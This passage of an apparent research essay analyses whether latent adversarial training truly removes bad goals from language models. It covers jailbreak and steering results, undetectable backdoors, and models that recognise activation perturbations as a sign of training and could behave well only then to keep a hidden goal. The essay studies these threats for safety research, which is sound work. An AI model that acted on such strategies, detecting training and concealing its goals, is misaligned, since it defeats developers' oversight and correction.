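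Grant and colleagues take the average difference between the hidden states of the two classes and add it to two class B states. The network then assigns both states to class A. The first unit produces this change for one state, as it could for a real input, while the third unit produces it for the other.

Suppose class A stands for bad behaviour, and we train the network to resist these two perturbations. Training on the first perturbation weakens the first unit's effect, which also reduces the bad behaviour on some real inputs. Training on the second perturbation weakens only the third unit, which no real input activates. The second unit is inactive under both perturbations, so training leaves its effect unchanged, and real inputs that activate it still produce the bad behaviour. The network would look robust to both perturbations, but training would have repaired only one of its two real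 faults.

Unrealistic states can also be harmless. A perturbation in a direction that the next layer ignores does not change that layer's output. Grant and colleagues add that a perturbation that is harmless on one input may alter the network's behaviour on another.

Training on unrealistic states can still protect a model from real attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version trained with LAT on 572 harmful requests, first normally, then with an attack that makes the model's answer begin with "Here", and then with steering.

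| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

The percentages are the share of requests for which each attack succeeded. Mishra and colleagues scored the answers by searching for set phrases, a crude measure of harm, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of LAT from any refusal training that accompanied it. Still, the trained model resisted an attack that its users could carry out, but not one that requires access to its hidden states.

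This is good news for a developer who only wants to stop jailbreaks. It is less reassuring about what the model learned, because the steered model could still produce the answers it had refused to give. Similarly, when Abbas and colleagues removed a LAT model's refusal direction, the model stopped refusing most harmful requests.

### What clipping leaves out

Casper and colleagues clipped perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the current batch. They don't make clear whether each neuron had its own range or all neurons shared one. A shared range would be looser, since a neuron with normally small activations could take the largest value found anywhere in the layer.

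Even clipping each neuron's activation to its own range would not guarantee a realistic state, because separate ranges ignore how activations vary together. If two neurons always have equal activations between 0 and 1, the state (1, 0) is within both ranges, although the network never produces it.

Grant and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Suppose new hidden states are built by copying some coordinates from one member of a set and the rest from another. All the new states will belong to the set only if it already contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. A convex set that meets this condition must be a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Real activations would fill such a box only if no neuron's activation restricted any other's.

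The gap between a box and a more natural shape grows with the number of neurons. Suppose realistic states fill a ball of radius r. In two dimensions, the corners of the surrounding box are about 1.4r from the centre. With 4,096 neurons, they are 64r away. The perturbation budget usually keeps an adversary far from these corners. Within that budget, though, clipping doesn't stop the adversary from combining activations that never occur together.

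### Basins around natural states

Later layers may process natural and artificial states differently, which offers another way to judge whether a state is realistic. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

They started with the activation vector x at one token position and moved it around a circle centred on zero. If u is a direction at right angles to x, with length 1, then the point at angle θ is

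γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. At 0° this is the original activation, and at 180° it is the exact opposite. All points on the circle have the same length, so differences between them come from direction alone.

Finlayson and colleagues passed every point through one or more layers and measured growth and speed. Growth is the vector's length after the layers divided by its length before them. Speed is how far the output moves when θ changes slightly, so it is higher when the layers spread neighbouring points further apart.

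In most layers, natural activations were in a region of modest growth with much higher growth on either side. Within that region, they were often at a small peak. To see whether this pattern was unique to natural activations, the researchers made two kinds of closely matched artificial ones. Gaussian activations were random vectors with the same averages and correlations as the natural ones. For shuffled activations, they took each coordinate from a different, randomly chosen natural activation.

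They then tried to tell natural activations from artificial ones by growth alone. They scored this test by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation shows more growth than a randomly chosen artificial one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Model | Gaussian, best layer | Gaussian, worst layer | Shuffled, best layer | Shuffled, worst layer |
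|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.835 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.990 | 0.525 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.998 | 0.503 |

The shuffled activations are relevant to clipping because every coordinate in them came from a real activation, so they would fall within limits set separately for each neuron. Yet in the best layers, growth separated them from natural activations almost perfectly. The worst scores came from the first or last layers tested, and growth separated the groups well at some of the depths where researchers apply LAT. At layer 4 of Llama, for example, the AUROC was 0.999 for shuffled activations and 0.963 for Gaussian ones.

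These results show that later layers can process a state differently from natural ones even when it matches them on simple statistics. They don't show that LAT's perturbed states are unnatural, because an adversary's perturbations are neither shuffled nor random, and a small one leaves the state much closer to a natural activation than the artificial states are.

Speed was low around each natural activation and highest about 90° away. When Finlayson and colleagues drew a circle through two natural activations, they found a separate low-speed region around each, with a barrier of higher speed between them. Pairs of artificial activations usually shared one low-speed region. The researchers call these regions attracting basins. Inside a basin, the layers keep nearby states together, and at the barrier they push states apart.

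The layers also appeared to correct artificial states. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial activations into Llama, many shrank at first, whereas natural ones grew moderately. After several more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the natural rate. The researchers take this to mean that the network had moved them into more natural regions. However, growth measures only length, so a perturbed state could return to the natural rate without recovering its original content.

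### Crossing from refusal to compliance

Basins also seem to correspond to behaviours. Finlayson and colleagues mapped Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations along the direction associated with refusal, using the requests "Why is the sky blue?" and "How do I poison someone?" Activations from the helpful answer and the refusal fell in different basins. The researchers then moved a single activation, at the first token of the answer about the sky, into the refusal basin. The model refused the harmless request, and its activations at later tokens mostly stayed in the refusal basin without further steering.

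This result comes from one model and two requests, and the steering made the model refuse instead of making it comply with something harmful. A larger experiment on languages supports the general idea that steering works by moving a state between basins. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese and compared two ways of setting the strength. One used the same strength for every activation, tuned on separate examples. The other set the strength separately for each activation, to place it at the bottom of the next basin.

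On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the model's most likely next token was clearly non-Chinese 8.2% of the time with the tuned strength and 6.6% with the basin method. The clearly Chinese share rose from 74.8% to 77.9%. The gains are modest, but the basin method needed no tuning of its own, which suggests that the barriers mark real changes in what the model will do.

### Robustness that has nothing to do with the goal

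If later layers pull a perturbed state back into the basin it came from, the model will behave as it would have without the perturbation. That gives us no information about its goal, because a model whose goal is to help and a model that behaves well only until it can pursue a different goal could both have these corrective layers, and both would give a good answer.

Other work finds similar correction. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites studies in which later parts of a network compensated after experimenters removed earlier ones, or in which a transformer tolerated having its layers swapped. Janiak and colleagues' plateaus, where the final hidden state barely moved until a change passed some threshold, may be another example. A model could have all these properties before anyone applies LAT.

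The amount of correction depends on the direction of the perturbation. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned hidden states in six language models towards various directions. They measured how far they had to turn each state before the state near the end of the network moved past a set threshold. Some directions represented concepts such as gender or wealth. The researchers found these by averaging the differences in hidden states between paired prompts like "He ran home" and "She ran home".

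They also tested mixtures of two concepts. Suppose a push of size a along the first concept, or of size b along the second, is just enough to cross the threshold. They modelled a combined push, with u along the first and v along the second, as crossing it when

(u/a)ᵖ + (v/b)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the network treats the concept directions like any others, apart from any difference between a and b. If p is larger, a mixture has to be stronger than a push along one concept. The measured p was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random directions. With p at 2.3 and a and b equal, an even mixture needs to be 2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) ≈ 1.05 times as long as a push along either concept.

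The networks therefore correct perturbations along concept directions less than they correct mixtures, but the 5% difference is small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested directions that an optimiser found by maximising their effect on later layers, without any information about concepts. For these, p was again above 2, though closer to it. A LAT adversary searches in a similar way, so it may find directions that the model uses to represent something, whereas random perturbations usually don't lie along such directions.

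Robustness to a perturbation is better evidence that the model learned the intended goal if the perturbation could have changed the model's behaviour. A perturbation that keeps the state in a benign basin tests whether the model can correct errors, while one that moves it into a harmful basin tests what the model does after it has started to misbehave internally, and whether training has changed that.

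LAT's perturbations probably include both kinds. Early in training, the adversary often succeeds, so at least some of its perturbations must cross into states that lead to bad behaviour. Later it fails, but we can't tell why from the failure alone. Training may have removed the harmful basin, or moved the barrier beyond the reach of the largest perturbation the adversary is allowed, which would be a form of raised threshold.

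### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Language models sometimes recover from a perturbation that has already affected what they write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated at every token of the answer. In one trial, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation.

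Another language model divided each answer into attempts and scored them. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly started again in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% of all trials the final attempt was better than the first. Each of the four smaller models recovered successfully in less than 1% of trials. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. The measure misses cases where a model returns to the subject without explicitly restarting, so it may understate recovery.

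McKenzie and colleagues then looked for the internal features involved. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and found 26 whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers that didn't. Setting these features to zero cut the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the rate of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features of similar strength had no such effect. The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries still occurred without them.

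The off-topic text itself partly explains the restarts. When the researchers gave the off-topic beginnings of these answers to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases. A restart therefore does not show that the model detected the steering.

Why the model stayed on the subject afterwards was harder to explain. The researchers scored the relevance of what the steered model wrote next in three situations. The average score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a relevant passage from an unsteered model, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text in the context accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism.

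Resistance to perturbation is separate from the model's goal. McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. The rate of repeated attempts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the rate of successful recoveries rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The instruction didn't change the model's weights, so the increase didn't come from training that could have given it a new goal.

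Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to improve the answer. LAT might have a different effect because it would steer the model during training, which the researchers did not do here.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish a harmful perturbation from a beneficial one. If a model had a bad goal and somebody steered it towards honesty, the same resistance could return it to its original plan. Their experiments used harmless and irrelevant subjects, so we don't yet know how strongly models resist steering towards deception or away from it.

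### When perturbations do reach real mechanisms

Experiments on refusal provide evidence that perturbing hidden states can activate mechanisms that real inputs also use. Perturbations would be of little use if they activated only mechanisms that real inputs never use. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) found refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by comparing hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. Adding a single direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

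The second result matters more here because adding a direction might trigger refusal through a pathway that normally does nothing, like the third unit in the artificial network. Removing the direction can stop ordinary refusals only if the models' response to real harmful requests depends on that component, or if the removal damages something else. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, which makes general damage a less likely explanation.

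They also found that one direction does not capture every kind of refusal. When they instructed the models to refuse all requests, even harmless ones, the five directions they tested were not enough to control the refusals reliably. An adversary that found the direction for safety refusals would have missed much of this other behaviour. It could likewise miss much of the effect of a bad goal that influences a model differently in different contexts.

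Che and colleagues found that language models more vulnerable to hidden-state perturbations also tended to be more vulnerable to attacks through their inputs. This held for attacks that the researchers had kept back for testing and for private attacks developed by the UK AI Security Institute. Adding the results of tampering attacks, such as hidden-state perturbations and fine-tuning, also improved predictions of how badly a model would do against the input attack that worked best against it.

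This supports using perturbations to estimate how vulnerable a model is, even if no prompt could produce the perturbed states. But a correlation across models and attacks doesn't guarantee that the estimate will be accurate for any one model. For example, the LAT model in Mishra and colleagues' test was far more vulnerable to steering than to the "Here" attack.

### Keeping the adversary realistic

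Casper and colleagues suggest looking for better ways to restrict the adversary. One possibility is to learn what natural activations look like and move perturbed states towards them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), Luo, Feng and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, on one billion residual stream activations from ordinary web text.

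One experiment used a diffusion model to repair steered states. Each steered activation was mixed with an equal share of noise, and the diffusion model then removed the noise in 20 small steps. The result kept much of the steered concept but looked more like a natural activation. Across tests of sentiment, specific features and personality traits, the language model wrote more fluently at the same concept strength. One of the traits was an "evil" persona, so a harmful concept can remain when a steered state is made more natural.

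Luo and colleagues did not train a model against the steered states they repaired, but a LAT adversary could pass its perturbations through the same repair process. However, the diffusion model handles one token position at a time, so its output could be a series of activations that are individually realistic but never occur together. It also learned from ordinary text. If a backdoor's trigger never appeared in that text, the hidden state it produces might look unnatural, and the repair could remove the state that LAT needs to reach.

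Grant and colleagues propose an extra training term for the interventions researchers use to study networks. The term pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states that have the content the edit is supposed to produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, applying the term weakly made edited states more natural without making the edits less accurate. Grant and colleagues warn that the term reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating unnatural pathways.

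This method needs natural examples of the intended content. Developers have plenty of examples for refusal or the Chinese language, but none for an unknown trigger or for a deceptive model's conclusion that training is over. In those cases, they would have to let the adversary go outside the range of natural examples without knowing how far it should go.

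## Could a model conceal a goal from the perturbations or recognise them?

An adversary can miss a bad mechanism because its budget is too small or because it searches among unrealistic states. A bigger budget or a better search might fix those problems but still fail if the model hides the mechanism or recognises the perturbations. Cryptographers have proved that someone who controls training can hide a behaviour from every efficient search. Experiments have shown that language models can recognise some perturbations, but not that this recognition makes them behave well under LAT.

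### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that gets any application approved after a few tiny changes, for example to the last digits of the requested amount. The paper presents proofs that in some cases the bank could not detect this with any efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proofs assume that certain standard problems in cryptography are hard.

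"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor that works with any model and uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can run the model but not look inside it has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. As in the RSA-2048 example, an adversary with access to the hidden states might still bypass the check by changing the hidden state that carries its result.

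Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but secretly builds a pattern into the random numbers that the algorithm uses. No efficient algorithm can then tell the model from a clean one. LAT's adversary is an efficient algorithm, so it could not succeed noticeably more often against the backdoored model than against the clean one, or the bank could use it to detect the backdoor. The bank therefore could not use a failed attack as evidence that the model had no backdoor.

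This proof covers only simple models with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer chooses the matrix so that it hides a secret vector z. Adding z to any input x barely changes the output, even if x + z should get a different answer.

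Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell such a model from an honest one, because the statistical difference between them shrinks roughly like √(m/n). An exhaustive search would find z, but honest models contain similar vectors too, and the trainer's advantage is knowing one of them. The best pair of inputs an outsider can find efficiently gives outputs further apart than the trainer's pairs do, by a factor that grows roughly like 2^(n/m). In one of the 2022 constructions, by contrast, the backdoor was well hidden but gave its owner no extra power, because outsiders could find stronger adversarial inputs than it provided.

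Perturbing the later layers would not expose this failure. The inputs x and x + z have almost the same hidden state after the first layer, so if LAT has made the response to x robust, the network will give the same response to x + z, whether or not that response is appropriate for x + z.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

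Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round at some maximum like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y reliably, we pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. The u cancels out. Even if the program is wrong about x + y itself, each of these three calculations has effectively random inputs, so the program gets all three right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. If we repeat this 101 times with new values of u, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time.

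This procedure works without looking for the errors, because we can rebuild any sum from other, randomly chosen sums. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs make assumptions about the task but none about the model, so they hold even if its maker designed it to be malicious. However, nobody knows how to rebuild a decision about whether to help with a request from the answers to random, unrelated requests.

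The 2022 paper offers a more general defence, which adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. This requires knowing roughly how far a backdoored input lies from the original. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker who targets a particular input can defeat this defence by corrupting the answers to all the inputs near it. LAT has a similar weakness because it examines only states near each training state. The addition procedure avoids this weakness by querying the program at points unrelated to the suspicious one.

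Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who sees the suspicious input in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker first chooses an ordinary function. The attacker then receives a random trigger and builds a second function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. (This ε is not the perturbation budget.) The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

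With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability

1 − Θ(d·ε),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible way. For neural networks, ARC notes, d is similar to the number of parameters. A defender facing a network with a billion parameters can therefore be confident only if the two functions disagree on far fewer than one input in a billion. ARC thinks this is a reasonable assumption for a deceptive model, because more frequent disagreements would have shown up in training.

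The defender's winning strategy is to train several new models on small random samples of the suspect model's answers and take the majority answer among them. The samples will probably miss the trigger, so the new models learn the ordinary behaviour. If their majority answer differs from the suspect model's, the defender flags the input.

But a defender limited to efficient methods cannot always detect a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues show that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide one in a general circuit so well that such a defender does barely better than guessing. This holds even though the defender is given the trigger, which a LAT adversary is not. Efficient defence is possible for some simpler kinds of function, such as decision trees of moderate size.

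ARC doubts that the voting strategy would work on a deceptive model. The model's trigger would depend on its reasoning about whether training is over, not on chance, so random sampling offers no special protection. New models trained from scratch might become deceptive for the same reasons. Other ways of favouring "normal" functions could also have this problem if reasoning towards a long-term goal is a simple and general way to do well in training.

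### Would ordinary training hide a goal this well?

These results describe what a malicious trainer could do. ARC considers it "rather unlikely" that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as its cryptographic construction. Bogdanov and colleagues give a reason to agree. Cryptographic systems usually depend on rigid arithmetic, and small changes can destroy their security, whereas networks learn by small adjustments from noisy data. But they also show that random compression, a common building block of machine learning, contains problems that no efficient algorithm is expected to solve. Those problems concern pairs of inputs that the network confuses, which is very different from hiding a goal.

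A cryptographic trigger would also be of little use to a deceptive model. The loan company can wait for a customer with the right signature, but a model with no accomplice needs a trigger that will occur without anyone arranging it. Developers can often imitate signs that training is over, such as news stories from a later date.

More realistically, a network might hide a mechanism well enough to defeat the search its developers actually run. It could defeat the short searches that LAT adversaries use without cryptography. ARC similarly says that trained networks are already largely obfuscated to the people who study them. Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that quite different activations can produce similar behaviour, so an adversary that finds one route to a behaviour may miss others. LAT could also make the problem worse by rewarding internals that resist its adversary, as Jermyn and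 a commenter discussed.

Evidence from ordinary backdoors is mixed. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that backdoors learned from poisoned data have none of the protection that cryptographers design into their systems. In their image classifiers, a gradient search could find inputs that looked nothing like the original trigger but still reached the backdoor's region of hidden states. This is encouraging for LAT because it suggests that the adversary doesn't need the exact trigger. But those inputs often still activated the backdoor after a defence had disabled the original trigger, so the defence had left the region in place.

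Developers of a model also have an advantage over the bank because they can observe all of training, including any stage when a mechanism was still easy to find. In the cryptographic constructions, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily spot the backdoor, and ARC suggests that a record of training might serve the same purpose as the key.

### Recognising noise

A model that recognised the adversary's interference would not need to hide its bad mechanism, only to keep it switched off in the meantime.

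*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi et al., 2026) tests whether eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, can detect perturbations that carry no meaning. Each prompt contained two sentences, and the researchers perturbed the model's activations at every layer and every token of one of them. They either applied dropout, which sets random activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, or added Gaussian noise, which consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. They then asked the model which sentence had been perturbed.

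With a strong enough perturbation, every model identified the perturbed sentence with about 80% accuracy or better, and most reached 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also answered at least 95% of easy questions about content correctly over a wide range of strengths, such as which sentence was about animals, so they weren't simply choosing the perturbed sentence regardless of the question. In most models, the perturbed sentence didn't stand out merely because it looked less probable.

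The researchers also showed the models one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed. Without any perturbation, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings that left comprehension intact, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. The perturbations rarely made the models say yes to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so a general tendency to agree does not explain these answers.

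One model, Olmo3.1-32B, was good at locating perturbations, but when asked whether it had been perturbed, it almost always answered no. Its developers have published versions from several stages of training, so the researchers could see when it became able to locate perturbations. The pretrained version already did so more often than chance, and every later version did so more than 95% of the time. On the yes-or-no question, though, the pretrained version was no better than chance. Later training made the model more likely to answer no when unsure, but didn't make it less sensitive to perturbations. If a model answers no, that is therefore only weak evidence that it carries no signal of the perturbation.

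The ability to recognise a meaningful concept seems to develop differently. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, although their training included no such injections. The most mundane explanation it offers is that models use a collection of narrow circuits, perhaps developed for other tasks, rather than a general ability to monitor thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of the process. The injected vector activates features just after the layer where it enters, and these suppress features in later layers that help determine whether the model reports an injection. Reliable detection of injected concepts appeared after preference training with methods such as DPO, whereas Olmo's ability to locate noise began to emerge during pretraining.

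### Training awareness

Developers sometimes use dropout in training to make a network less dependent on any single activation, and switch it off when people use the model. A model that can recognise dropout therefore has some evidence about whether it is in training, regardless of the prompt. Fornasiere and colleagues discuss this as "training awareness".

They worry that this gives a model an incentive to hide its preferences. A model that prefers a different answer from the one its developers reward could give the rewarded answer when it recognises dropout, so that training updates don't change it, and give its preferred answer otherwise. Removing clues from the prompt would not help, because this clue is in the activations.

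According to their technical reports, the eight models had not been trained with either perturbation, so the experiment shows that they can recognise the perturbations, but not that they use this ability. Fornasiere and colleagues leave open whether training with dropout would improve it. Many recent language models are trained without dropout, and a model may have other ways to tell training from deployment. The paper cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports that recent models can make this distinction.

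LAT could give a model a clearer clue than dropout that it is being trained. Its perturbations have larger effects because an optimiser chooses them to do damage, and nobody applies them after release. A model could not gain simply by misbehaving whenever it noticed no perturbation, because training and testing also include ordinary runs. But recognising perturbations would help if the adversary activated the conclusion that training is over, because the model could detect the interference and disregard the conclusion. After release, real evidence would lead it to the same conclusion without interference, and the model would act on that conclusion.

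### A detector for particular directions

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether a steering vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. They built a vector for each of 500 concepts by comparing a model's activations for a prompt about the concept with its activations for neutral words.

The best of the seven models, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections on 121 new concepts and named the right concept for 71.2%. Before fine-tuning, it had detected 7.9%. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. In the main tests, none of the seven models reported an injection when there wasn't one.

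The researchers also used other methods to build vectors for the same concepts, all of the same length, and tested them on the Gemma 2 9B detector. It detected most of the vectors that pointed roughly the same way as those in its training, but at most 9% of those built by methods that gave quite different directions, and none of the random ones. So it had not learned a general ability to detect disturbances in its activations.

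This seems to contradict Fornasiere and colleagues, whose models recognised random noise without any special training. The main reason for the difference is that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained their models to report no injection when the injected vector was random. One in eight of their detection examples contained a random vector of the same length as a concept vector.

The perturbations also differed in extent. Fonseca Rivera and Africa changed one vector, at one layer and one token. Fornasiere and colleagues changed two vectors in every layer for every token of a sentence. In a model with 64 layers and a sentence of 15 tokens, that is 1,920 altered vectors, which leaves far more for the model to detect. LAT usually falls between the two, with perturbations at one or a few layers and many tokens. Its directions are neither random nor taken from a list of concepts, so neither study shows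 how easily a model would recognise them.

### Does recognition help a model resist?

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also tested whether models that detect steering can resist it. They asked five models 150 factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. Training a model to detect steering made it easier to steer.

| Model | Concepts detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | Steered to the wrong answer, after training |
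|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

The increases range from about 4 to 25 percentage points, but they partly reflect how the researchers counted wrong answers. Strong steering often made the original models produce nonsense, which did not count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The detection-trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead.

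Fine-tuning had damaged the models in other ways. Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%. Because of this damage, the experiment doesn't show that detection itself weakens a model, but it does show that a model can report an intervention accurately and still do what the intervention pushes it to do.

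The researchers' analysis of Gemma suggests why. As an injected vector passes through the layers, the network gradually turns it towards a direction that all the concepts share, and the model's report depends on that direction. Alignment with this direction rises from about 0.2 where the vector enters to about 0.75 at the last layer, where 1 is a perfect match. Nothing appears to carry this signal back into the computation of the answer. The signal also becomes clear only in the last layers, so few layers remain for it to influence unless the model writes something down and reads it at the next token.

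The restarts that McKenzie and colleagues observed come closest to linking the detection of steering with resistance to it. The 26 features they connected with restarts were on average 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in ordinary answers, and their activity fell once the model began to correct itself. But the model may have been reacting largely to its own off-topic text rather than to the steering itself. Recovery was also most common within a narrow range of steering strengths, as weaker steering left little to correct and stronger steering did too much damage.

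Neither study trained models against an adversary. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance may require training a model to give correct answers despite injected perturbations, which is close to what LAT does. Their finding that a model can detect perturbations without resisting them may therefore not hold for a model trained with LAT.

On the other hand, a LAT adversary would actively work against recognition. It follows the gradient through the whole network, including any part that detects perturbations. Suppose a change of length 5 would switch on a bad behaviour, but the change leaves a mark that a detector picks up, and the detector switches the behaviour off again. The adversary must then also cancel the mark. If that takes a change of length c at right angles to the first, the total length is

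√(5² + c²).

With a budget of 6, the adversary succeeds if c is 3, because the total is about 5.8, but fails if c is 4, because the total is about 6.4. When c is 4, recognition protects the bad behaviour much as a higher threshold would, and a slightly larger budget would expose it. The real trigger leaves no mark, so it still sets off the behaviour at full strength.

A model that behaved well strategically under LAT would have to recognise optimiser-chosen perturbations, treat them as a sign of training, and let this affect its answer. It would also need another goal that gave it a reason to do so. The experiments support only the general idea that models can recognise perturbations, and only for kinds not designed to escape notice.

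### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to test whether LAT teaches a model to behave well by recognising its perturbations. To test this, experimenters could start with a model that has a planted backdoor with a known trigger. They would train one copy with LAT, a second with random perturbations of the same length, as Casper and colleagues did for comparison, and a third on the same data without perturbations.

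The experimenters would then look inside the LAT copy for a signal that separates perturbed runs from ordinary ones. Finding one would prove little, since even a simple classifier can probably tell them apart. They would have to remove the signal to test whether the model's good behaviour depends on it. They would also need a perturbation that produces the signal without disturbing the backdoor, which they could check on the copy trained without perturbations.

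The three explanations of LAT's success predict different results, assuming that the real trigger is strong enough to pass any raised threshold.

| Test on the LAT copy | Removal | Raised threshold | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger, no perturbation | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour | Bad behaviour |
| Real trigger with a harmless perturbation | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour | Good behaviour |
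| LAT adversary, with the recognition signal removed | Good behaviour | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour |

Removing the signal might damage the model in an unrelated way, so the experimenters should also remove random directions of similar strength and repeat the tests on the other two copies. A fourth copy, trained to switch its backdoor off when it recognises a perturbation, would show whether the method can detect such recognition.

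Even clear evidence that a model recognises perturbations could reflect a simple reflex, in which a certain pattern in the hidden state switches the backdoor off. To test for strategy, experimenters could vary the model's beliefs before LAT by training some copies on documents saying that developers perturb models only in training, and others on documents saying that perturbations continue after release. A reflex should work the same way in both groups. If the models behaved better under perturbation only when they believed it meant they were in training, their good behaviour would depend on that belief.

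## What evidence would show that the goal itself changed?

An experimenter who knows a backdoor's trigger can check whether the planted behaviour survived LAT, but that check doesn't show what goal the model now pursues. To find that out, we need tests where a model with the intended goal would behave differently from a model in which training only suppressed the old goal.

Experimenters can put the model where the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different actions, or in situations unlike those in training. They can also change what the model represents about its own situation, or change an internal representation of a goal and see whether behaviour changes accordingly. The table shows what each hypothesis about LAT's success predicts for a model that behaved badly before LAT and now withstands every perturbation the adversary finds.

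| Test | Removal | Raised threshold | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two goals call for different actions | The model doesn't pursue the old goal | It pursues the old goal when the signal for it is strong | It pursues the old goal under conditions the perturbations never reproduced |
| The situation is unlike training | The old behaviour stays away | The old behaviour returns if the situation produces a strong signal | The old behaviour returns in situations far from the perturbed ones |
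| Experimenters make the model represent testing as over | Good behaviour | Bad behaviour if the change is strong enough | Good behaviour if the change misses the mechanism or the model recognises it |
| Experimenters activate the old goal's representation | No effect | The old behaviour returns at high strength | No effect at the known location, although the real trigger still works |

A model could lose the old goal without gaining the intended one, so each test should also check that the model does what the intended goal requires.

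### Mazes in which the goals disagree

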